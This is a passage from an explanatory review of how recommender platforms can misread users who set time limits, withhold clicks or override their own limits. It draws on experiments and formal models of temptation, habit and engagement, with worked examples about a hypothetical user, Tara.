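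*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a simpler way to interpret the same evidence, which is to treat the state of the home as a choice from all the states it could be in. On this view, Ben chose to have an empty cupboard rather than a full one. But the original problem recurs one step earlier, because the observer has to know which options Ben had when he made that choice. He couldn't have chosen a full cupboard if his flatmate won't allow crisps in the house.

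More recent work on arranged homes mostly concerns where objects should go. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a robot that looks at a partly arranged home to decide where the owner would want new objects. The robot must find a place for every object, so it cannot conclude that Ben would rather not have the crisps. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains arrangements by four considerations: what fits the space, what people use often, what belongs together and where people would expect to find things. None of these covers keeping something out of reach to avoid using it. A robot that relied on them might assume that Karl had put his cigarettes in the attic because he rarely wanted one.

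Watching people change an arrangement may be more informative. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let people correct a robot by moving objects while the robot's motion stays the same. Only the moved object can then explain the correction, which reveals preferences that people can't express by correcting the robot's movements. If a robot unpacked the shopping and Ben took the crisps back out of the cupboard, it could tell that he had removed them deliberately. But Ana might also take them out, to make room for something else, so the robot would still have to ask why.

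## How do people limit what platforms show them, and do the limits hold?

Many restrictions people place on their use of digital services leave no record with the company that runs the service, whereas a robot in Ben's kitchen can at least record that he took a bag of crisps out of the cupboard. Someone can set a daily limit for Instagram on their phone, block it during working hours, unfollow an account that wastes their time, or scroll past a video they would enjoy because they don't want to see more like it. Each of these reduces *engagement*, the clicks, viewing time and similar behaviour that a platform records, but the platform often can't tell that a restriction was the reason.

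### What the platform can see

*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tools that limit many apps in the same way, such as a timer that locks the user out, from features that change a single app, such as a switch for turning off autoplay. Tools of the first kind are easy to find. A review of 367 digital self-control tools, cited in *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), found that about 60 per cent of those on Google Play blocked apps, and about half of those for Chrome hid distracting features, such as Facebook's newsfeed.

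What a platform can record about a restriction depends largely on where the restriction takes effect.

| Restriction | What the platform is likely to have on record |
|---|---|
| A time limit or blocker outside the app | A shorter visit, or no visit |
| A browser extension that hides the feed | A visit without clicks on the feed |
| Muting or unfollowing an account, or turning off autoplay | The change of setting and its date |
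| Private browsing or a second account | Viewing that it can't link to the user's main account |
| A click withheld to influence later recommendations | An item that it showed and the user ignored |

Even when a restriction is recorded, the reason for it may be unclear. Two people might unfollow the same celebrity gossip account, one because they find it dull and the other because they find it hard to stop reading.

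Time limits also address only some of what people want to change. When Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users for the SwitchTube study, 40 per cent said they were trying to take more control over how they spent their time there. Of the changes people wanted to make, 37 per cent were to spend less time on YouTube. But 51 per cent were to watch more of one kind of video or less of another, which a timer can't help with.

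### A limit for each app

The best evidence on time limits comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). In spring 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

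A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could also use the app to set a daily limit for any other app on their phone. A new or changed limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could loosen one on impulse. The app warned participants five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then closed the app they had limited. Most participants could get more time by pressing a snooze button, but they usually had to wait for it.

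Setting a limit was optional and earned no reward, but 89 per cent of people with the tool set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the twelve-week experiment, 78 per cent still had such a limit. Only about 4 per cent used an option to turn the limits off for good. On average, people with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without it, a reduction of 16 per cent.

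The limits held only in part. Applied to participants' earlier use, the limits on Facebook, browsers, YouTube and Instagram alone would have cut it by 44 minutes a day. The actual reduction was half that, mainly because participants could snooze the limits. They also spent about 12 more minutes a day on other apps, where they were less likely to have set limits, so their total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes a day.

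People got the tool at random, so the two groups had the same tastes on average. But a program that inferred tastes from viewing time would rate people with limits as liking Facebook less, and whatever they opened instead more, than people without limits.

Take-up also overstates how much participants wanted the limits. After three weeks with the tool, they would give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks, but about 42 per cent would give up nothing. Those who had the tool reported fewer signs of addiction, such as using their phone for longer than they intended, but their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

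### How 22 minutes became 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. They observed a reduction less than half that size and used a model to estimate the rest.

In the model, a person planning ahead values $x$ minutes of use at $u(x)$, but when the time comes, they choose as though it were worth $u(x) + \gamma x$, where $\gamma$ measures temptation. Use is also habit-forming. Past use builds up a stock $s$, which makes further use more attractive:

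$$s_{t+1} = \rho(s_t + x_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the stock that carries over from one period to the next.

The evidence for habits came from a second part of the experiment, in which Allcott and colleagues paid a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

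A simplified calculation shows how habits enlarge the estimate. Suppose removing temptation cuts use by 22 minutes a day, and each minute of reduced use weakens the habit enough to cut later use by a further $h$ minutes. The total reduction is then

$$22 + 22h + 22h^2 + \dots = \frac{22}{1-h}$$

To reach 48 minutes, $h$ has to be about 0.54.

If habits work this way, the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues think this may reflect some loss of motivation. Only the 22 minutes were measured, so the 31 per cent depends on the model for the other 26. The true share could be higher, though, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed all self-control problems, and people probably sometimes snoozed a limit because they were tempted.

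People also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A recommender that discounted everyone's viewing time by 31 percent would therefore be wrong about most of them.

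### Limits that people can dismiss

Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, the tools that come with most phones, let people override a limit immediately. In the experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five snooze settings. One added time immediately, three imposed a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and one allowed no snooze. The 22-minute reduction is an average over all five, so it probably overstates the effect of a limit that people can dismiss with a tap. As of June 2026, the results for each setting were still forthcoming.

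Even a short wait might work, according to the brief. If temptation fades quickly, someone who has to wait a few minutes for more time will decide much as they would have in advance. Suppose Nils reaches his limit on YouTube and judges, by his own standards, that another half hour of clips would leave him 2 units worse off. If he can have it immediately, the temptation is worth 5 units and he continues. If he has to wait five minutes, the temptation is worth only 1 unit and he stops. But he will still wait for a training video worth 4 units that he needs for his job. A complete block would keep him from watching the training video as well as the clips, and a limit he could dismiss with a tap wouldn't keep him from watching either.

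In their review of earlier research, Lukoff and colleagues found that stronger enforcement of limits generally reduces screen time more, but can frustrate people so much that they abandon the tool. Users of HabitLab, a tool that offered restrictions of varying difficulty, tended to start with hard ones and move gradually to easier ones.

There is little evidence on whether the built-in tools reduce use. The 2026 brief reports that people rarely use them, partly because they are hard to find in settings menus, but gives no figures. In the experiment's first survey, only 5 per cent of people said they already used another app to limit their phone use. These people couldn't take part, but most of the rest set limits once the survey had guided them through the steps. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. So a platform shouldn't conclude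 that people who have never opened its time-limit menu are happy with how long they spend there.

According to the brief, the European Commission preliminarily found in 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Acting for the algorithm

People can also restrict what they see by changing how they respond to it. Most recommendation algorithms learn from behaviour, and their designers usually assume that a person's reaction to an item depends only on the item. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built.

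Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay them. The researchers told half the participants that the player would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new. The player chose all the songs in both sessions at random, so differences between the groups couldn't come from what they heard.

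People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes averaged 11.7 likes and dislikes in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked their listening time. People who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for about a fifth less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

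People may have been trying to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain why those who heard about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those who heard nothing. Their instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes. Another result fits less well with the idea that people act to improve their own recommendations. If they do, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect to receive recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people may bring habits from services like Spotify, but some participants may instead have wanted to help the algorithm learn.

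The experiment showed people sending more signals, but the evidence that they withhold clicks comes from a survey afterwards, in which nearly half of participants described trying to influence their recommendations on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. The survey question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have led more people to report it.

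### What a withheld click reveals

Suppose YouTube shows Nils a football clip one evening, and watching it would be worth 2 units more to him than scrolling past. He believes that if he clicks, football will displace the cookery videos he likes for the next five evenings, and that he will lose half a unit on each of them. Clicking is therefore worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 units to him. Under the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1, he clicks 38 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent if he ignored the effect on later evenings.

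An observer who treats Nils's response as a judgment of the clip alone will infer a value of −0.5 and conclude that he mildly dislikes football. The error is 2.5 units, exactly the value he places on keeping football from taking over his feed. Unlike Ben's crisps, the clip was available, and Nils turned it down. But he was choosing between watching football tonight with more of it to come, and scrolling past with a more varied feed. This was also the first stage of a two-stage choice, because it helped determine what he would be offered tomorrow.

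Nils's behavior depends on how he thinks the algorithm works, even if he is wrong. If he believed that it counted only likes, he could watch the whole clip without pressing the like button. Someone reading his log might then infer that he enjoys football, though his tastes would be the same. Clicks that a platform collects under one algorithm may therefore be poor predictors of what people will do under another, or after they read an article about how the current one works.

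Nils may want less football because he enjoys the cookery videos more, or because he knows he would watch a feed full of football until two in the morning. Cen and colleagues' model covers only the first reason, since its users don't struggle with temptation. Either way, a platform that shows him less football gives him the feed he wanted, despite misjudging his tastes. The misjudgment does harm when the platform uses it to decide something else, such as whether to tell him that his team has reached the final.

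### A feed with a switch

Lukoff and colleagues built three versions of SwitchTube, an app for watching YouTube videos. Explore opens with recommendations and plays the next video automatically. Focus opens with a search box, hides recommendations unless the user asks for them, and has no autoplay. Switch lets people choose between these two menus and change whenever they like. They call Switch an *adaptable commitment interface* and acknowledge that the name sounds like a paradox, since people can abandon the commitment without penalty.

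Forty-six Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube tried each version for a week. After using the app, they rated how in control they felt, how satisfied they were, and how well that session fitted their goals.

| Median result | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
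| Fit with personal goals (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People rated Focus and Switch above Explore on all three questions. The difference between Switch and Focus was statistically clear only for satisfaction. The Focus results also show that a restriction need not reduce viewing time. In Focus, people started fewer videos than in Explore, 11 rather than 16.5, but typically spent longer on each. A platform that measured only minutes would not have detected that they were watching more of what they had come for.

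With Switch, people changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. Some of these changes may have been lapses, but people often searched in Focus for a particular video, then turned on Explore to see related ones. One participant looked up cake decorating this way, so that the recommendations started from a subject he had chosen. This resembles the earlier survey's finding that YouTube users felt that search gave them control and that autoplay and recommendations took it away.

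The study's design favours Switch and Focus in some ways. Everyone used Switch last, after two weeks of practice. Explore added the word "viral" to every search to make the results distracting, and its recommendations weren't personalised as YouTube's are. Better recommendations might have made Explore more satisfying and harder to leave. Lukoff and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on YouTube itself, so they can't say whether any version reduced viewing overall.

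The most useful feature of Switch for an observer is that its log records both stages of the choice, first the mode people selected and then what they watched in it. The videos alone can mislead. In Focus, one participant watched a 15-minute yoga routine and then another. In Explore, the same person went from a relaxation video to a celebrity cooking challenge to a hip-hop video. Someone who saw only the Explore videos would not have guessed that this person also watched yoga routines.

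## What should a recommender learn when a user breaks their own limit?

A platform that knows about a user's limit still has to decide how to interpret what the user watches after overriding it. Suppose Tara sets a limit of 30 minutes a day on a video app. Over 20 evenings, she keeps to the limit on 8 and overrides it on 12. On the evenings she overrides it, she watches for 90 minutes on average. In the first half hour, she usually spends 20 minutes on Spanish lessons and 10 on prank clips. After an override, she watches only prank clips.

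### What viewing time suggests

In total, Tara watches 400 minutes of lessons and 920 minutes of clips. If an observer treats each minute as a softmax choice between the two, with $\beta$ at 1, the inferred utility of clips is higher than that of lessons by ln(920/400), about 0.83 units. If the observer excludes the minutes after the overrides, the utility of lessons is higher by ln(400/200), about 0.69. The 12 evenings with overrides supply 82 per cent of her viewing, so a system trained to predict viewing time will give them the most weight as evidence of her taste.

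The other 8 evenings may even lower the recommender's estimate of her interest in the lessons. If her phone closes the app halfway through a lesson and the platform has no record of why, it looks as if she lost interest.

The error can also reinforce itself. Suppose the system fills 70 per cent of Tara's feed with clips, to match their share of her viewing, and she watches whatever comes up. Her first half hour will then contain 21 minutes of clips instead of 10, and the new data will seem to confirm the old. Lerman (2026) describes this kind of loop in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, and argues that engagement data over-represent fast, emotional reactions because these are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, which makes them easier to predict. Tara's limit took a few seconds to set and left one entry in a settings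 menu, while her overrides left 12 hours of viewing data.

### Four explanations for the overrides

Temptation is a plausible explanation for the 12 overrides. Lukoff and colleagues cite a study in which people reported failing to resist media use 76 per cent of the time, the highest failure rate of any temptation studied. But at least three other explanations also fit.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
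|---|---|
| Temptation | Tara wants to keep the limit the next morning and wishes she had stopped; a short wait before she can continue makes overrides rarer |
| The limit was too low | She stops at a similar time on most evenings; in the morning she raises the limit |
| She changed her mind | The overrides begin partway through and continue; in the morning she drops the limit |
| Special occasions | The overrides coincide with particular events or videos; she keeps to the limit otherwise |

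The platform already has some of this evidence. If overrides were equally likely on any evening, the chance that all 12 would come after the 8 evenings without one would be 1 in 125,970. That order would strongly suggest that something had changed. She might have changed her mind, or an early lapse might have made her lose faith in the limit, as with Ben's vow.

The platform could separate these two possibilities by asking Tara in the morning whether she wants to keep the limit, raise it or remove it. Her answer would still be only a forecast, and it wouldn't settle whether that forecast should outweigh what she does at night. The explanation may also vary from evening to evening. If Tara stayed up for a football final once and drifted from clip to clip on the other 11 evenings, no single label for her would be right.

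### Why longer visits can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how someone can choose to open an app and then stay longer than they wanted. The user first deliberates about whether to visit. After each video, they may continue to the next on impulse. If they don't, they can deliberate again and decide to leave. The paper judges the result by the user's deliberate preferences. It assumes a well-meaning platform, so the problems it identifies don't depend on a conflict between profit and users' interests.

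In the model, $p$ is the probability that a video triggers the impulse to continue, which they call its *moreishness*. After each video, there is a probability $q$ that the user would still benefit from another. While that lasts, a video is worth $\bar v$ on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the averages are

$$\text{videos per visit} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

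$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the videos the user came for. The second covers the videos they watch after they have had enough, each of which leaves them worse off by $W$.

Suppose Tara's videos last six minutes each, $\bar v$ is 3, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8. She then wants five videos on average, which fits her 30-minute limit.

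| Moreishness $p$ | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

Tara's actual average is 66 minutes, or 11 videos. A platform could raise that to 15 videos by making them more moreish, but she would then get no benefit from her visits. If it went any further, she would stop opening the app, so the platform would see her viewing grow steadily and then suddenly end. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

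Visits can also get longer for a good reason. If impulse played no part and Tara benefited from more videos, with $q$ at 0.91, her visits would again average 11 videos, but her net benefit would be 22 instead of 4.

Removing everything moreish would not solve the problem either, because a video that draws people in may also be more enjoyable. If $\bar v$ rises from 3 to 4 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1, Tara's benefit is highest when $p$ is about 0.55. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. For example, people keep watching a long series of instructional videos if they need all of it to learn what one short video could have taught them. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

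### Does the prompt interrupt the impulse?

Kleinberg and colleagues' model also applies when Tara reaches her limit. They treat a suggested break as an item with little value and little pull, which gives deliberation a chance to take over. If people often leave right after a break, they were probably watching on impulse. The 8 evenings when Tara stopped are therefore evidence of moreishness, provided she would have continued without the prompt.

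The meaning of the 12 overrides depends on how well the prompt works. Suppose it hands control to deliberation with probability $r$, and otherwise Tara continues on impulse. If she would deliberately choose more on a share $w$ of evenings, the share of evenings with overrides is

$$1 - r(1-w)$$

For this to equal 12/20, $r(1-w)$ must be 0.4. If the prompt always works, Tara deliberately wanted more on 60 per cent of evenings, but if it works 40 per cent of the time, she may never have wanted more.

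A five-minute wait might interrupt the impulse more reliably. If Tara then overrode the limit on only 4 evenings out of 20, she wanted to watch more on at most 20 per cent of them. This bound assumes that the wait never stops her from watching a video she really wants, so the platform would have to keep the wait short.

### What it costs to steer the feed

Tara could also try to change the feed by turning down clips. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this would be worthwhile for her. In the model, users deliberate about whether to accept a recommendation, but impulse determines how long they then watch. The algorithm maximises engagement, and can infer whether a user benefits more from lessons or from clips only from which recommendations they accept.

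Suppose Tara watches for 60 minutes whenever she accepts a clip and 20 minutes whenever she accepts a lesson. If she always accepts both, an algorithm that maximizes viewing time will offer only clips. Lessons bring in more viewing time only if she accepts fewer than one clip in three while still accepting every lesson.

Each refusal has a cost, because clips are still worth something to her. Say a lesson is worth 10 units and a clip 8, and she multiplies the value of each later interaction by a further factor of $\gamma$. If she accepts clips for ever, they are worth $8/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If refusing one clip gets her lessons from then on, refusing is worth $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is more only if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a minimum planning horizon:

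$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

Here $r_b$ is the value of the better item and $r_a$ the value of the more tempting one. Tara has to look about 5 interactions ahead. If a clip were worth 9, she would have to look 10 ahead, so steering takes the most foresight when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. Someone who looks far enough ahead loses only a fixed amount while steering, but someone who doesn't keeps losing with every clip. The threshold applies when users like Tara are too few to change the algorithm's first recommendation.

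A button for showing lack of interest would make this easier, even if pressing it took some effort. If pressing it takes Tara 0.5 units of effort, the horizon she needs falls from 5 interactions to 3.9. She can then press the button and still watch almost a third of the clips, instead of refusing them all to show that she isn't interested.

The limit on her phone doesn't help her steer in this way, because it blocks both lessons and clips. Her overrides wouldn't mislead Shirali's algorithm, which ignores how long people watch after accepting an item, but they would mislead one that trains on viewing time. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm starts with an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. Real users would have to learn how the feed works and what they like as they used it, so steering would probably take them more effort.

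### Choosing one thing and rating another

Steering leaves the work to Tara. Anwar and colleagues, whose distinction between lasting value and immediate appeal helped to explain Ben's empty cupboard, want the recommender to do it by estimating both from choices and ratings. If an item has enrichment $u$ and temptation $v$, a person chooses by the first of these scores and rates by the second:

$$\lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)v, \qquad \lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)v$$

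Their main assumption is that $\lambda_F$ is greater than $\lambda_C$, so ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do. Their reason is that people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

Suppose that for Tara a lesson has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a clip has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9. With $\lambda_C$ at 0.25 and $\lambda_F$ at 0.75, the lesson has a choice score of 3.5 and the clip 7.25, so she picks the clip. Their rating scores are 6.5 for the lesson and 3.75 for the clip. A platform that knew both weights could recover the clip's enrichment $u$ and temptation $v$ from its two scores. The scores add up to 11, which is $u+v$, and differ by 3.5, which is half of $v-u$, so $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 9. If Tara rated clips while still laughing at them, the two weights might be nearly equal, and the platform would learn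 little from her ratings that it couldn't learn from her choices.

In practice the platform has to estimate the weights too, using many people's choices and ratings. It also needs to know something about what people would do instead of watching. Anwar and colleagues assume that the appeal of these alternatives follows a normal distribution and that the platform can learn their average enrichment, perhaps from short surveys.

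The alternatives matter because a recommendation doesn't help someone who turns it down. Suppose that late in the evening Tara's alternatives are gambling online, with an enrichment of 0, and going to bed, with an enrichment of 7. Both have a choice score of 5.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Choice score | Result if the alternative is gambling | Result if the alternative is bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
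| Lecture | 9 | 3 | 0 (gambles) | 7 (goes to bed) |
| Science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prank clip | 2 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

If Tara would otherwise gamble, the platform should recommend the science show, which is tempting enough to keep her. If she would otherwise go to bed, it should recommend the lecture, because she will turn it down and get some sleep. When the platform doesn't know which alternative she has, it should pick the item with the highest average result, which is the science show if both alternatives are equally likely.

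Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform can do this afresh in each round and still get the best total over the series. They call the rule *locally greedy*. They show that if a strategy opens with a lesser item, the platform can replace it with a better one, or change the order, without losing any enrichment on average. The platform must know everything except which alternative the person has at that moment. The person's tastes must also stay fixed, so the proof doesn't cover the habit-forming use that Allcott and colleagues found.

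### A test on film ratings

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the rule produced more enrichment than recommending by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks. Anwar and colleagues then turned to MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films people were offered or turned down, so the researchers had to simulate this. They sampled some users and films, put each user's ratings in order of time, and worked out what a recommender based on ratings would have offered at each point. They counted each rating of a film outside the sample as the user choosing an alternative to the platform.

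They also assumed that temptation did not affect these ratings. They used the ratings and the simulated offers to estimate how tempting each film was to each user. They then treated the estimates as true and simulated 50 more rounds of choices. Their rule again did better than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

This shows that the rule works with realistic patterns of film ratings if people choose as the model assumes. It isn't evidence that they do, because no real person chose a film that the rule had recommended. The assumption about ratings could also cause errors. If temptation partly influenced Tara's ratings, as above, a platform that made this assumption would put a clip's enrichment at 3.75 instead of 2, and so recommend it over an evening activity with an enrichment of 3.

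The model doesn't include limits that users set for themselves. On the 8 evenings when Tara stopped at 30 minutes, a platform using it would record that she preferred some alternative to everything on offer. It would overestimate how much going to bed appeals to her, and might conclude that a dull recommendation is enough to send her there. Anwar and colleagues do suggest letting people choose at the outset between the recommender they propose and one based on engagement, and they expect the self that makes this choice to prefer theirs. That would be a choice between menus, like Dora's choice of restaurant, and Noor's objection that people may already feel tempted when they choose would apply to it.

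### Surveys and return visits

A platform can also ask people whether they are glad they watched. Surveys yield far less data than viewing does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out where viewing time is a reliable guide. For example, a platform could compare satisfaction across visits of different lengths. In Tara's example with $p$ at 0.9, the average benefit of a visit rises with its length to 3.7 at about 9 videos, then falls to 0.7 at 20. With $p$ at 0.5, it keeps rising. If a platform found that satisfaction was lower after long visits, it could infer that its videos were too moreish.

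This assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't, and that they judge the visit by their deliberate preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose asking people how long they want to spend, which Tara has already indicated by setting a limit. If she wants 5 videos and watches 11, then $p/(1-p)$ is 6 and $p$ is 0.86. But if she set the limit too low, this estimate overstates how moreish the videos are. A platform also shouldn't aim only to minimise unwanted viewing, since people who never open the app have no unwanted viewing.

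Return visits provide much more data than surveys. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, whose work Anwar and colleagues describe, use the probability that someone returns as a sign of long-term satisfaction. This makes sense if people decide whether to visit by deliberating. But Tara opened the app on all 20 evenings, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that shows only that she expected a net benefit, not whether it was 4 or 22.

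Return visits are more informative when people's alternatives vary. Suppose $W$, the value of Tara's time elsewhere, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 on a given evening. If the videos weren't moreish, she would open the app every evening. If $p$ is 0.86, she would open it only when $W$ was below 1.36, which is 45 per cent of evenings. The platform could therefore test a change to the feed by checking whether visits became longer but less frequent.

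The signal fails when people open the app without deciding to. Tara may open it out of habit, or because a friend sends her a clip. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a shared video can start a visit before the user has thought about whether to open the app.

### Telling the recommender in words

Tara might instead write, "More Spanish lessons, and no prank clips after nine." Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a system that lets people steer a recommender with such requests. It adds a term to the usual score for each item:

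$$\text{new score} = \text{usual score} + w \times \text{predicted fit with the request}$$

The usual score comes mainly from predicted engagement, and $w$ sets how much the request counts. To predict the fit, Carroll and colleagues had a large language model judge how well films matched simulated requests. They then trained a smaller, faster model on 220,000 of these judgements, because running the large model on every item would be too slow for a platform with billions of them. The smaller model processes each request once and can search the whole catalogue, whereas many earlier systems could only reorder a short list.

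They tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a website for rating films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films with the system and eight minutes with only filters for genre and decade. On seven-point scales, users rated their control at 5.4 with the system and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The system also recommended fewer films they had already seen, 5 per cent against 15 per cent with filters alone. Users marked 16 per cent of the system's recommendations as interesting, against 14 per cent with filters alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

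These participants were film enthusiasts picking films to watch later, so the study is weak evidence of what Tara would watch after half an hour of clips. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Carroll and colleagues also used only one value of $w$, so their study doesn't show how a platform should balance requests against engagement.

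Other recent experiments suggest that the way a platform collects people's wishes matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview to a baseline feed 48 per cent of the time and preferred the baseline 29 per cent of the time. When they specified their wishes through a structured manual process instead, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, too close to show a preference. *Compass* (2026) tested a feed that used people's lists of what they wanted to see more of and what they wanted to avoid. With 15 participants and 62 sessions, this feed matched the "more of" list from the start, while the comparison feed moved towards it only gradually.

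Following people's wishes can change a feed a great deal. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged feeds for themselves, and these feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random feeds did. This result doesn't show which kind of feed the participants would have been happier with after a month.

Relying on instructions works only if people know what they want and take the trouble to say so. The system also needs a way to handle changes to those instructions. If Tara asks for prank clips at 9.30, her request conflicts with her earlier one, and the system has to work out whether the new request is a lapse. It could delay any change to a standing instruction until the next day, but then it would also refuse her on a special occasion.

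### Giving the overrides less weight

Platforms already use some information besides engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues mention satisfaction surveys and break reminders that users can add to their feeds. Carroll and colleagues report that platforms give some weight to surveys and user controls, but that people rarely use controls such as "See less often" buttons, which often don't work well. Neither paper describes a platform that treats viewing after an override differently from other viewing.

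A simple approach is to count the minutes Tara watched after overriding her limit at a fraction of their length. Clips make up 70 per cent of her viewing if those minutes get full weight, 58 per cent at half weight, and 33 per cent at zero weight. Lessons overtake clips once the weight drops below 0.28. The right weight depends on why she overrode the limit. If she did it to finish a series she loved, a low weight discounts the best evidence of what she enjoys.

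If the recommender ignored the overrides altogether, it would still be learning from the first 30 minutes. Brown's argument that behavioural signals correlate poorly with people's second-order desires would support ignoring the overrides, but it applies to those 30 minutes too. The limit also affects what Tara watches before she reaches it, since having so little time may lead her to put her lessons first. And ignoring overrides does nothing for people who have the same difficulty stopping but have never set a limit, including naive users who see no need for one.

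Under Anwar and colleagues' model, the platform could make better use of the overrides by counting them towards a clip's choice score without assuming that the clip is good for her. The overrides then raise the estimate of how tempting clips are, while the estimate of their enrichment comes from her ratings, her morning answers and the limit itself. If she says she was glad to stay up for the final, the platform can also raise its estimate of the final's enrichment.

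A platform can use an estimate of temptation to choose what to show a user near her limit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, whether Tara can stop depends on the video she has just watched. If the platform shows her a lesson at minute 25, she is more likely to decide deliberately when the prompt appears, and she can still override the limit. A platform that wanted longer visits could use the same estimate to show her a clip instead.
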